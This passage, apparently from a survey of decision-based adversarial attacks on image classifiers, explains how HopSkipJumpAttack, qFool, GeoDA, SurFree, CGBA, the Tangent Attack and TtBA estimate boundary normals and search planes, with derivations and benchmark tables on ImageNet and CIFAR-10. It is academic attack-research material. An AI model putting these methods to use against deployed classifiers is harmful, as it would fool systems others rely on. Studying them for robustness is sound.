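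## Estimating the boundary's normal direction from labels

Ray-search attacks test how the distance to the decision boundary changes as a ray turns. Another family of attacks works from a point on the boundary, estimates the normal direction there, and uses it to choose the next adversarial point.

If the boundary is flat and its nearest point is at distance r from the source image, a ray at angle φ to the normal reaches it after r/cos φ, as in the earlier two-value example. An attacker who knew the normal could therefore find the smallest perturbation with a single binary search along it. Finding the normal takes more queries, and Liu and colleagues (2026) object that methods that estimate it typically need a large number of them.

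### Averaging scored offsets

HopSkipJumpAttack estimates the normal from small random steps, or offsets, around a boundary point. Let x_t be a point that a binary search has placed next to the boundary. The attack draws B random vectors u₁, …, u_B of length 1 and queries the image x_t + δu_b for each, where δ is a small number. It scores the result φ_b = +1 if the label is adversarial and −1 if not. The estimate is the average

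v = (1/B) Σ φ_b u_b,

rescaled to length 1.

On a flat boundary, an offset is adversarial exactly when it points toward the adversarial side. Multiplying the other offsets by −1 makes them point that way too. When all the offsets are then averaged, their components along the normal add up because they have the same sign, while their components along the boundary point in random directions and mostly cancel. Chen and colleagues prove that on a smooth boundary the expected value of this average aligns with the normal as δ shrinks to zero.

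In practice δ can't be too small, because binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. If the offsets are shorter than the remaining gap, they all get the same label and carry no information. HopSkipJumpAttack sets δ to the current distance from the source divided by d, the number of pixel values. A random offset of that length moves about as far along the normal as the largest gap the binary search leaves. In sensitivity tests on CIFAR-10, the best of five lengths was ten times larger than this formula gives. At a distance of 40 on a 224×224 colour image, the formula gives a δ of about 0.0003, which changes a typical pixel value by less than a thousandth of one step on the 0–255 scale. The method therefore assumes a classifier that accepts unrounded pixel values.

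If x_t lies slightly inside the adversarial region, more than half of the offsets score +1. To correct for this, the attack subtracts the average score from each score before multiplying it by its offset. With 70 adversarial offsets out of 100, the average score is 0.4, so the adversarial offsets get a weight of 0.6 and the others get −1.4. The two groups then have equal total weight, which makes the estimate less noisy.

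*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still uses this estimator, but in a latent space, a compressed representation of images, instead of in pixel space.

### One iteration of HopSkipJumpAttack

Iteration t starts from a boundary point x_t.

1. **Estimate.** The attack queries 100√t offsets and computes the direction v.
2. **Step.** It moves from x_t along v, into the adversarial region, by the distance between x_t and the source image divided by √t. If the new point is not adversarial, it halves the step until it finds one that is.
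3. **Search back.** It runs a binary search along the line from the new point to the source image. The crossing becomes x_{t+1}.

The step usually moves the point further from the source, and the search back toward the source then reduces the distance. In the two-value example, suppose the current point is where the 60° ray meets the boundary, 3 units up and 5.2 across, at distance 6 from the source. If the estimate is exact, the first step moves the point straight up by 6, to a height of 9. The line from there to the source crosses the boundary 3 units up and 1.7 across, at distance 3.46. The next iteration reduces the distance to 3.15.

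The number of offsets grows from 100 in the first iteration to 200 in the fourth and 500 in the 25th. Chen and colleagues chose this schedule to reduce the variance of the estimate as the attack proceeds. Early on, the point is far from the best one, so even a rough direction brings a large improvement. Close to the best point, little improvement is left, and a noisy step can easily make the result worse. On a 224×224 colour image, the first iteration uses at least 127 queries: 100 for the offsets, 26 for the binary search and at least one for the step.

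Chen and colleagues also prove that the procedure converges to a point where the line from the source meets the boundary at a right angle. They assume that the exact gradient is available and that steps shrink as t^(−q), with q strictly between 1/2 and 1. The attack uses q = 1/2, just outside that range, so the support for this step length is mainly experimental. In tests on CIFAR-10, this choice worked better than constant steps and steps that shrank as 1/t.

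The gain over the Boundary Attack was large. The table gives median l2 distances on 100 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the attacked classifier.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| OPT, untargeted | 33.6 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, untargeted | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
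| HopSkipJumpAttack, targeted | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

The estimator also works on models that have no gradient. Chen and colleagues attacked a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) that first converted every pixel of an MNIST digit to black or white. With the threshold at half brightness, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. The estimator has more trouble with random labels, such as those from a defence that classifies an image by a majority vote over random points around it. Near the boundary, the label can change from one query to the next. HopSkipJumpAttack was unstable against this defence until Chen and colleagues made its binary search coarser.

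### How accurate the estimate is

The usual measure of accuracy is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction. Xu and colleagues give a formula for it in their paper on ARS-OPT, whose one-query tests produce the same kind of signed average. For q offsets in d dimensions, all perpendicular to one another, the expected squared cosine is

E[cos²] = (1/d) · (1 + (2/π)(q − 1)).

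To derive the formula, let n be the true unit normal and a_i the component of offset u_i along n. Scoring turns each a_i into |a_i|, so the sum of the scored offsets has a component of |a₁| + … + |a_q| along n. The offsets are perpendicular and each has length 1, so the sum has length √q and the cosine is (|a₁| + … + |a_q|)/√q. Squaring the numerator gives q terms of the form a_i², which average 1/d, and q(q − 1) terms of the form |a_i||a_j|, which average 2/(πd). Dividing by q gives the formula. HopSkipJumpAttack doesn't make its offsets perpendicular, but a few hundred random vectors in 150,528 dimensions are very nearly perpendicular.

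For d = 150,528 and q = 100, the expected squared cosine is 64.0/150,528, or about 0.000425. The typical cosine is the square root, 0.021, or an angle of 88.8°.

| Offsets | Typical cosine | Angle to the true normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0026 | 89.9° |
| 100 | 0.021 | 88.8° |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 86.3° |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 78.1° |
| 150,528 | 0.80 | 37.1° |

Even with one offset per dimension, the estimated direction is still off by 37°, because the scores give only the sign of each component, not its size.

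An estimate 89° from the true normal is still useful, because the distance along a ray to a flat boundary is inversely proportional to the cosine of that angle. A random direction has an average cosine of about 0.002 in absolute value, and a ray with that cosine travels about 490 times the minimum distance r to reach the boundary. The estimate from 100 offsets has a cosine about ten times larger, so its ray travels about 49r. If the nearest boundary point is at an l2 distance of 0.1, those distances are 49 and 4.9. On a flat boundary, the estimate also always leads toward the boundary, whereas half of all random directions lead away from it. The estimate's cosine varies by less than a tenth from one draw to the next.

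Repeating the estimate also helps because, although each estimate is almost entirely error, the errors from separate iterations point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while the small components along the normal add up. HopSkipJumpAttack benefits from this because it adds each new step to the current point, which keeps part of the contribution of earlier queries.

When the number of queries q is much smaller than the dimension d, the cosine between the estimated and true normals grows with the square root of q, so doubling it takes four times as many queries. The cosine is also inversely proportional to the square root of d, which is why later attacks such as QEBA draw their offsets from a lower-dimensional space.

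### qFool and GeoDA: searching from the source image

HopSkipJumpAttack uses the estimated normal only to step from the current boundary point. If the boundary is nearly flat, the normal at that point is almost the same as the normal at the boundary point nearest the source image, so an attack can instead search from the source along the estimate.

qFool, which Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) introduced in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, does this in untargeted attacks. It adds random noise to the source image until the label changes and runs a binary search back to the boundary. It estimates the normal there from scored offsets, adjusting their length so that about half are adversarial. It then searches from the source along the estimate, and the crossing it finds becomes the next starting point.

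qFool decides greedily how many queries each iteration gets. It keeps adding offsets while they still reduce the perturbation fast enough, and then moves on. With 10,000 queries on 250 ImageNet photographs, it never used more than four iterations, and the last one took most of the queries. A cheap early iteration brings the starting point closer to the source, where the boundary between it and the nearest point is more nearly flat, and the expensive final estimate is then more useful. On ResNet-50, qFool reached an RMSE of about 0.010, compared with 0.034 for the Boundary Attack.

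Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, turned the same idea into a general method. GeoDA replaces the boundary near a known boundary point x_B with a hyperplane, the flat surface of all points z that satisfy

w · (z − x_B) = 0,

where w is the normal. The shortest l2 perturbation that reaches this surface runs along w. Under the l-infinity norm, the best perturbation moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the matching entry of w. GeoDA estimates w from scored offsets, searches from the source along the resulting direction until the label changes, and repeats the process at the new boundary point.

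With an exact normal, GeoDA solves the two-value example in one iteration, reducing the distance from 6 to 3. Restarting each search from the source is a drawback when the normal is noisy, because on a flat boundary the final distance would depend only on the last estimate, and the queries used for earlier estimates would be wasted. Rahmati and colleagues suggest averaging new estimates with old ones, or drawing offsets that favour the previous direction.

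### Dividing the queries among iterations

Rahmati and colleagues also work out how GeoDA should divide its budget. They prove that with exact normals and limited curvature, each iteration eventually multiplies the gap between the current distance and the smallest possible one by a factor λ below 1. A limited number of queries adds an error to each iteration, which they take to be proportional to 1/√N_t, where N_t is the number of queries in iteration t. Every later iteration multiplies that error by λ as well, so an early mistake has mostly faded by the end and a late one has not. Minimising the total remaining error for a fixed budget gives

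N_{t+1} / N_t ≈ λ^(−2/3).

Rahmati and colleagues set λ to 0.6 after trying several values on ten images, and gave the first iteration 70 queries. With these settings, each later iteration gets about 1.41 times as many queries as the one before. A budget of 5,000 queries covers ten iterations, the last of which uses about 1,500.

Theory supports increasing the number of queries at each iteration, but the rate of increase comes from tuning. For a convex boundary with radius of curvature R, the proof gives λ = r²(R − r)/(R²(R + r)), which is at most about 0.09. The number of queries would then have to grow at least fivefold from one iteration to the next. The λ that worked best was much larger, which suggests that real progress is slower than in the idealised case.

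The table gives median l2 distances from the tests by Rahmati and colleagues on ResNet-50, using 350 ImageNet photographs.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | qFool | HopSkipJumpAttack | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.9 | 16.1 | 14.6 | 11.8 |
| 5,000 | 24.7 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 20,000 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

GeoDA's distance after 1,000 queries fell to 8.2 when offsets were drawn only from low image frequencies. Under the l-infinity norm, the full-space version reached distances of 0.053, 0.022 and 0.009 at the three budgets, compared with 0.062, 0.031 and 0.012 for HopSkipJumpAttack.

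GeoDA's lead is less certain than it appears in the table. Chen and colleagues had measured distances of 9.8, 2.3 and 0.8 for HopSkipJumpAttack on the same architecture, all smaller than GeoDA's full-space distances, though on different photographs. The GeoDA paper's appendix also lists the same three GeoDA distances for ResNet-50 with different query counts (500, 2,000 and 10,000), so one set of counts must be wrong.

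Xu and colleagues later compared the two attacks on other networks. The figures are mean l2 distances over 1,000 images in untargeted attacks.

| Attacked classifier | Attack | 2,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 44.5 | 26.3 | 11.7 |
| Inception-v4 | GeoDA | 20.1 | 14.3 | 9.7 |
| Swin Transformer | HopSkipJumpAttack | 45.9 | 27.3 | 10.6 |
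| Swin Transformer | GeoDA | 36.9 | 28.0 | 19.1 |

GeoDA is clearly better with few queries. HopSkipJumpAttack catches up as the number of queries grows, and on the Swin Transformer it has overtaken GeoDA at 4,000 queries. GeoDA discards earlier estimates, which would partly explain why its lead shrinks. A more strongly curved boundary would explain the difference in results between the two networks, but Xu and colleagues did not measure curvature.

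### How flat the boundary is

The main evidence for flatness comes from earlier work that shares some authors with qFool and GeoDA. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the boundary's curvature there in every direction along its surface. The curvature was close to zero in the large majority of directions. It was substantial in a few, and these were largely the same from one image to the next.

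Those few directions matter because adversarial perturbations lie largely within them. Fawzi and colleagues took the 200 directions in which the boundary was most consistently curved and measured the share of a perturbation's length that lay within them. The share was 0.25 for random noise, while for adversarial perturbations it was 0.64 on one network and 0.60 on the other. GeoDA relies on curvature being low on average over thousands of directions, but the boundary can still curve strongly in the directions most important to an attack. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) illustrates this with two-dimensional cross-sections of one network's boundary near an image, which range from highly curved to flat depending on the directions chosen.

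The meaning of curvature also depends on scale. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces joined at edges, so its curvature is either zero or undefined everywhere, as *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out. A useful curvature figure has to describe how the boundary bends over some distance, and for an attack the relevant distance is the length of its steps.

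GeoDA's experiments give indirect evidence at that scale. Rahmati and colleagues compared three schedules and found that spending the whole budget on one estimate did worst, behind both an even split and the growing schedule. A single estimate would be the best plan if the boundary were perfectly flat, and they attribute its result to curvature, whose effect only further iterations can correct.

Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, measured the boundary's curvature directly, using only labels. At each iteration, Sun's method fits a circle to the boundary in the plane containing the source image, the current boundary point and the estimated normal. The curvature is relative to the current distance from the source, so a value of 1 means the circle's radius equals that distance. Sun reports average logarithms of these values, which must be natural logarithms given the cut-off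 of 1,000 on the values.

On a standard ImageNet network, the typical radius in untargeted attacks was between 0.9 and 2.4 times the current distance, so the boundary is not flat over the length of a search from the source. The premise of a flat boundary holds better on CIFAR-10, where the radius in untargeted attacks was about eleven times the distance once the attack had come within 1 unit of the source. The sample was small (50 pairs of images), and the circles describe the boundary only in the planes that the attack searched.

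The boundary curves much more sharply in targeted attacks. On ImageNet, its typical radius of curvature was 0.04 to 0.11 times the current distance. One likely reason is that an untargeted attack can end in any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to enter the region of a single class, which may be narrow. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) point out in *CGBA* that a search along the estimated normal can then miss the adversarial region.

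GeoDA only performs untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard dropped the flat approximation of the boundary because the source image and the target-class image can be far apart. Their targeted version of qFool takes a small step from the current boundary point along the estimated normal, then searches back toward the source, much as HopSkipJumpAttack does.

Sun also measured the error of the estimated normal within the search plane by comparing each ordinary estimate with a second one made from 100 offsets confined to the plane. On CIFAR-10, the two directions typically differed by 48° when the attack began with 10 offsets per estimate and by 38° when it began with 40. The accuracy formula gives a much larger error, 85°, for 40 offsets in all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Sun's errors are smaller mainly because the comparison excludes everything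 outside the plane, but also because the attack drew its offsets from low frequencies, which makes the estimate more accurate.

Sun concludes that with errors this large, an attack can hardly rely on the estimate being perpendicular to the boundary, even within the plane. The attack still uses the estimate because it tends to point into the adversarial region. Better estimates also led to flatter parts of the boundary, and the typical curvature fell by about a quarter when the number of initial offsets rose from 10 to 40. An attack can therefore use the estimate to choose a plane and use further queries to find the direction within it, as CGBA does by searching along a semicircle.

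## Moving along circles and tangents

CGBA and the Tangent Attack use the estimated normal to choose a plane to search, while SurFree chooses its planes at random. In all three attacks, the plane contains the source image and the current adversarial point, and the attack moves along a curve in that plane to its next point.

### The best point in a plane

Let δ be the distance from the source image x to the current point on the decision boundary, and let u be the unit vector from x toward that point. Let v be a unit vector perpendicular to u. The points x + au + bv, for all real numbers a and b, form a plane through the source and the current point.

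Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance D from x, with a unit normal n that points toward the adversarial side. A point in the plane is on the boundary when

a(n·u) + b(n·v) = D.

The current point has a = δ and b = 0, so n·u = D/δ. The boundary therefore crosses the plane in a straight line, and the distance from x to the nearest point of that line is

δ_new = D / √((D/δ)² + (n·v)²).

With D = 1, δ = 10 and n·v = 0.1, the line is a + b = 10. Its nearest point to the source is a = b = 5, at a distance of 7.07.

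The attacker knows a curve that contains this nearest point, even without knowing D or n. The shortest path from the source x to a line meets the line at a right angle, so x, the nearest point and the current point form a right-angled triangle. By Thales's theorem, the nearest point lies on the circle whose diameter joins x and the current point. A ray from x at angle θ to u meets this circle at distance δ cos θ, so θ is the only unknown. On a flat boundary, the points on the circle are adversarial from the current point up to the nearest point and non-adversarial beyond it, so a binary search over θ finds the nearest point.

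How much the attack gains depends on v. The formula can be rearranged as

(D/δ_new)² = (D/δ)² + (n·v)²,

so each plane adds (n·v)² to a quantity that reaches 1 at the closest boundary point of all. The table shows the result of one perfect search with D = 1 and δ = 10, for an image with 150,528 pixel values.

| Choice of v | n·v | New distance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical random direction | 0.0026 | 9.997 |
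| Normal estimated from 100 scored offsets | 0.021 | 9.79 |
| The example above | 0.1 | 7.07 |
| Exact normal, made perpendicular to u | 0.995 | 1 |

Progress is faster when the current point is far from the best one. At δ = 100, the same random direction shortens the perturbation by 3%, compared with 0.03% at δ = 10.

### SurFree: random planes

SurFree uses no queries to estimate a normal. Maho and colleagues noticed that in attacks such as HopSkipJumpAttack and GeoDA, the perturbation stays the same size for long stretches while the attack queries its offsets, so they used those queries to try more directions instead. SurFree draws v at random and makes it perpendicular to u and to the last 100 directions it tried.

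Maho and colleagues derive the circle in a different way, by finding the angle that gives the next point the best chance of being adversarial if it must be closer to the source by a fraction α. On a flat boundary, this angle satisfies cos θ = 1 − α, however the boundary is tilted within the plane. The points given by this rule for different values of α are exactly the points of the circle. To shorten the perturbation by 13%, for example, an attack should turn the ray by 30°.

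Because v is random, the attack doesn't know whether to turn toward it or away from it. Each iteration has up to three steps.

1. **Draw a direction.** SurFree picks a new v.
2. **Find the sign.** It queries the points on the circle at 30°, −30°, 20°, −20°, 10° and −10°, and stops at the first adversarial one. If all six fail, it gives up on this direction, shrinks the angles by 2% and draws another.
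3. **Refine.** It runs a binary search between the successful angle and the next larger one, using at most ten queries. After a success, it enlarges the angles by 2%.

On a flat boundary, this procedure reaches the closest boundary point after searching every perpendicular direction once. That guarantee is of little use for a photograph, which has 150,527 such directions. By the formula above, halving the distance from 10 to 5 with D = 1 would take about 4,500 random directions. SurFree does better in practice, partly because it draws its directions from selected image frequencies.

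The table gives the share of 350 ImageNet photographs for which each untargeted attack on ResNet-18 reached an l2 distance of 10 or less. All attacks started from the same adversarial points. QEBA is a lower-dimensional variant of HopSkipJumpAttack.

| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13% | 23% | 40% |
| GeoDA | 25% | 52% | 70% |
| QEBA | 32% | 46% | 69% |
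| SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% |

SurFree's advantage was largest at 500 queries. QEBA overtook it at about 3,750, and after 10,000 queries the mean distances were 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 4.63 for GeoDA. SurFree's early lead was partly due to its choice of frequencies. When Maho and colleagues switched it to the frequency transform that GeoDA and QEBA use, it stayed ahead only until about 800 queries.

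Maho and colleagues also tried to correct for the boundary's curvature. After the binary search, an optional step finds a third boundary point at half the angle, fits a quadratic curve through the three points and moves to the curve's minimum. In tests on MNIST, this step sometimes shortened the perturbation substantially. But it needed two more binary searches per direction, and the attack progressed more slowly overall than the plain version, which treats the boundary as flat.

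### CGBA: the same circle in a better plane

Reza and colleagues dispute that skipping normal estimation saves queries. Their attack, CGBA, searches the same circle as SurFree, and Sun notes that the two differ only in the plane. CGBA estimates the normal at the current point from scored offsets and uses the plane that contains this estimate and u. The estimate also shows which way to turn, so CGBA searches only the semicircle on the side of the estimated normal.

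Iteration t uses 30√t offsets, starting with 30 at t = 1. CGBA then queries the point on the semicircle at 45° from u. If that point is adversarial, CGBA continues toward the source, querying at 67.5°, 78.75° and so on until it finds a non-adversarial point. It then repeatedly halves the angle between the non-adversarial point and an adversarial one.

This search always finds a boundary point, because the label must change somewhere along a semicircle that starts at an adversarial point and ends at the correctly classified source image. The perturbation also can't grow, since no point on the circle is further from the source than the current point.

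A straight search from the source along the estimated normal, as in GeoDA and untargeted qFool, has neither property. In the earlier example of a flat boundary with D = 1 and δ = 10, a ray along a normal estimated from 100 offsets travels about 49 units to the boundary, nearly five times the starting distance. The semicircle in the plane containing the same estimated normal and the current direction meets the boundary 9.79 units from the source. The gain is small, but the attack keeps the progress of earlier iterations because the plane includes the current direction.

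Curvature makes straight searches worse, even with an exact normal. Reza and colleagues analyse a parabolic boundary whose lowest point is a distance h directly above the source. They place the current point where a 45° ray from the source just touches the parabola, at a distance of 2.83h. A search from the source along the exact normal hits the opposite arm at the same distance, so the attack gets no closer to the source. If the touching ray is any steeper, the search misses the parabola. A search along the semicircle reaches the boundary at 1.12h.

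They also compared the two searches on ResNet-50. For each of 1,000 photographs, both searches started from the same boundary point and used the same estimated normal. The semicircle search gave clearly smaller perturbations at every number of offsets they tried.

### CGBA-H: stopping inside a narrow region

In a targeted attack, the adversarial region is often narrow in the search plane. The semicircle may enter it at the current point and leave through the other side after a small turn. CGBA then finds a boundary point only slightly closer to the source than the current one.

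CGBA-H searches along the same semicircle but stops earlier. It tries half the angle between u and the estimated normal, then a quarter, then an eighth, until it finds an adversarial point. From there it runs a binary search straight toward the source. If the narrow region extends toward the source, this search can follow it.

In the parabola example, the exact normal is at 90° to u, so CGBA-H first tries 45°. The point at that angle is inside the adversarial region, directly above the source at a distance of 2h, and the search straight down from it ends at a distance of h, the smallest possible. The example's symmetry favors CGBA-H. On a flat boundary, CGBA-H usually stops before reaching the best angle and does slightly worse than CGBA.

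The experiments mostly fit this account. The table gives median l2 distances on ResNet-50, over 1,000 ImageNet photographs for untargeted attacks and 1,000 pairs for targeted ones.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack, untargeted | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| GeoDA, untargeted | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 |
| SurFree, untargeted | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 |
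| CGBA, untargeted | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| CGBA-H, untargeted | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, targeted | 64.27 | 34.58 | 7.99 |
| CGBA, targeted | 78.99 | 41.71 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H, targeted | 56.01 | 21.83 | 4.03 |

In targeted attacks, CGBA is worse than HopSkipJumpAttack at 1,000 and 5,000 queries but better at 20,000. Reza and colleagues suggest that once the attack is close to the source, the boundary looks flatter from there. This is consistent with Sun's measurements, in which the curvature of targeted boundaries, relative to the current distance, fell as the distance shrank. It may also explain why CGBA-H is slightly ahead of CGBA at 1,000 queries even in untargeted attacks, when the current point is still far from the source.

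In targeted attacks, AHA came closest to matching CGBA-H. It draws random steps around the average of its earlier queries. At 1,000 queries, its median of 56.55 was almost the same as CGBA-H's, but at 20,000 its median of 8.23 was much worse.

Part of the lead that CGBA and CGBA-H had over HopSkipJumpAttack comes from the search space, because they drew their offsets from low frequencies while HopSkipJumpAttack worked on all pixel values. On CIFAR-10, where every attack searched the full space, the differences in untargeted attacks were smaller. Against a PreActResNet-18 network, the median was 0.409 for CGBA and 0.531 for HopSkipJumpAttack after 1,000 queries, and 0.135 and 0.140 after 20,000. CGBA-H kept more of its advantage in short targeted attacks. Against WRN-40, another convolutional network, it reached 2.69 after 1,000 queries, compared with 4.03 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 6.22 for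 CGBA.

CGBA also did well against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Reza and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training flattening the boundary, and Sun later measured such flattening. In targeted attacks at distances of 30 to 40, the boundary's typical radius of curvature was 0.84 times the distance on the most robust of three adversarially trained versions and 0.04 times on a standard ResNet-50.

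A better starting point can also help targeted attacks. The usual method runs one binary search toward a random photograph of the target class. Reza and colleagues tried 50 photographs, screening each new direction with a single query, as RayS does. This added about 110 queries and cut the starting distance from around 85 to below 55. The table doesn't reflect this gain because every attack in it started from a single photograph.

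### The Tangent Attack

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021) had already improved HopSkipJumpAttack's step in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*. They asked which direction a step of fixed length R from the current point should take so that the search back toward the source meets the boundary as close to the source as possible.

The points within reach on the adversarial side form a hemisphere of radius R around the current point. Of the lines from the source that meet this hemisphere, the tangent lines turn furthest from u. On a flat boundary, turning further brings the line closer to the best direction, as long as the tangent point is adversarial. In high dimensions there are many tangent lines, and Ma and colleagues prove that the best one lies in the plane containing u and the normal. The attack can compute that line's tangent point without any queries.

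A tangent line meets the hemisphere's radius at a right angle, so the tangent point lies on the Thales circle, at the angle θ where sin θ = R/δ. In the worked example, let R = 5 and let v be the estimated normal. HopSkipJumpAttack moves 5 units along v, which turns the ray by 27°, and its search back ends at a distance of 7.45. The Tangent Attack turns the ray by 30° and ends at 7.32. A full search of the circle gives 7.07.

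The proof assumes that the boundary is flat and the estimated normal is exact. It also requires R to be small enough that the tangent point is adversarial. The attack ensures this by testing the point and halving R until the test succeeds. Iteration t starts with R = δ/√t, as in HopSkipJumpAttack. In the first iteration, this places the tangent point at the source, so the first test fails and R is halved at least once. Later iterations may need only one test.

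The Tangent Attack is therefore close to CGBA-H. Both pick an adversarial point on the same circle in the same plane and search straight back from it, but they choose the angle differently. CGBA-H did better in tests by Reza and colleagues (5.78 versus 13.98 after 1,000 untargeted queries), probably more because of its low-frequency offsets and smaller first estimate (30 offsets rather than the Tangent Attack's usual 100) than because of the curve.

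For boundaries that bend toward the adversarial side, Ma and colleagues replace the hemisphere with half of an ellipsoid that is taller along the normal than it is wide. This allows a fairly long step where the hemisphere would require halving R repeatedly. They use a height-to-width ratio of 1.1 on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

Their own tests show a clear gain over HopSkipJumpAttack only in targeted attacks on ImageNet. The figures are mean l2 distances over 1,000 images.

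| Attacked classifier and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, targeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 95.3 | 52.5 | 30.4 |
| Inception-v3, targeted | Tangent Attack | 80.3 | 42.1 | 25.6 |
| ResNet-101, targeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 63.1 | 31.0 | 16.9 |
| ResNet-101, targeted | Tangent Attack | 58.0 | 27.7 | 15.4 |
| ResNet-101, untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 27.4 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
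| ResNet-101, untargeted | Tangent Attack | 26.8 | 7.7 | 4.1 |

On CIFAR-10 the two attacks performed almost equally throughout. The ellipsoid changed the ImageNet results by less than 3% and helped mainly in untargeted attacks. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because the boundary is smoother in targeted attacks. Later work by Sun and by Reza and colleagues found the opposite, and the difference between the two versions is too small to reveal much about the shape of the boundary.

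Later tests found less benefit. Reza and colleagues used the generalised version and measured medians of 7.87 for the Tangent Attack and 7.99 for HopSkipJumpAttack after 20,000 targeted queries on ResNet-50. Their largest gain was on ViT, where the medians after 1,000 targeted queries were 49.8 for the Tangent Attack and 61.8 for HopSkipJumpAttack. In targeted l-infinity tests by Yuan and colleagues, the Tangent Attack succeeded on 33.3% of ImageNet images within 5,000 queries, compared with 35.5% for HopSkipJumpAttack. The tangent argument is based on l2 distances, so it gives no reason to expect a gain in l-infinity tests.

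The tangent step can still be added to other attacks without extra offsets. When Ma and colleagues added it to a version of QEBA, the mean distance on three ImageNet networks was 4% to 5% larger at 300 queries, but about 5% smaller at 1,000 and 1% to 3% smaller at 10,000.

### TtBA and the two-thirds rule

The Two-third Bridge Attack, introduced in *TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), uses two rays of equal length to locate a better one between them. It combines the current direction with a normal vector, and a weight k sets the normal's share. A small k usually shortens the ray, while a large k turns it too far and lengthens it again. A binary search finds k_bridge, the value at which the ray returns to its original length, and the attack then uses two-thirds of k_bridge.

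On a flat boundary, a similar rule follows from the geometry. A ray's length depends only on its angle to the best ray in the plane, so the best ray lies midway between two rays of equal length. For small turns, the angle is roughly proportional to k, so the best weight would be about half of k_bridge.

Two-thirds would therefore turn the ray about a third too far on a flat boundary. This error has little effect. If the best ray is 20° from the current one, the new ray overshoots it by about 7° and is only 0.7% longer. Wang and colleagues present two-thirds as an observation rather than a derived value, and it may reflect the curvature of real boundaries.

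They also use k_bridge to measure the boundary's shape, which helps the attack detect when it is stuck near a local minimum. They report better results than earlier targeted and untargeted attacks on most of the classifiers they tested, using datasets from MNIST to ImageNet.

### Queries for the plane and queries for the curve

The table shows how three of the attacks divide their queries at iteration t.

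| Attack | Choosing the plane | Searching within it |
|---|---|---|
| SurFree | none | 1 to 6 to find the sign, then up to 10 |
| CGBA | 30√t | about 18 at a distance of 10 |
| Tangent Attack | 100√t | 1 or more to set R (at least 2 when t = 1), then a binary search |

In the tenth iteration, CGBA uses 95 queries to choose the plane and fewer than 20 to search it, while the Tangent Attack uses 316 to choose its plane. CGBA-H uses as many queries as CGBA to choose a plane. With 1,000 queries, CGBA can search about 11 planes and SurFree roughly 100 or more.

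Under the flat-boundary formula, a random direction adds 1/d to (D/δ)² on average, where d is the number of pixel values. The accuracy formula for scored offsets implies that a normal estimated from q of them adds about 0.64q/d. One fully searched random direction therefore adds about as much as 1.6 offsets, but SurFree usually takes six or more queries to search it. Over 1,000 queries, CGBA's 11 planes use about 770 offsets and should add roughly three to five times as much to (D/δ)² as SurFree's random planes.

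CGBA's measured advantage over SurFree is much smaller when neither attack uses a reduced search space. On CIFAR-10, the medians after 1,000 untargeted queries were 0.409 for CGBA and 0.428 for SurFree on PreActResNet-18. SurFree was slightly ahead on WRN-40, at 0.493 versus 0.498. SurFree also led on ImageNet after 1,000 queries (8.93 versus 10.49) when both attacks searched a space that was only slightly reduced, but CGBA was ahead by 2,500 queries. The calculation for a flat boundary therefore overstates the value of an estimated normal, and CGBA's large early lead on ImageNet depends on drawing the offsets from low frequencies.

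Refining the search curve has produced smaller gains than changing the search plane. Sun's attack, CDBA, replaces the second part of CGBA's search with a curve that adapts to the boundary. It first finds a new boundary point on the semicircle, then assumes that the boundary between the old and new points is a circular arc of unknown radius. For each possible radius, one point on the arc is closest to the source, and together these points form the new search curve. To save queries, CDBA tests one point on this curve and returns to the semicircle if that point isn't adversarial.

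In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the mean distance after 1,000 queries was 89.1 for CGBA, 63.9 for CGBA-H and 62.8 for CDBA. Most of the improvement came from stopping inside a narrow region, as CGBA-H does. Modelling the curvature, as CDBA does, reduced the distance by only another 2%.

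## The Triangle Attack and the law of sines

Like SurFree, the Triangle Attack searches random planes through the source image and the current adversarial point, and uses no queries to estimate the normal to the decision boundary. Unlike SurFree, it doesn't return to the boundary after each step, and it can search along a range of arcs instead of a single circle. Wang and colleagues (not the group behind ADBA and TtBA) derive its step rule from the law of sines.

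### The triangle

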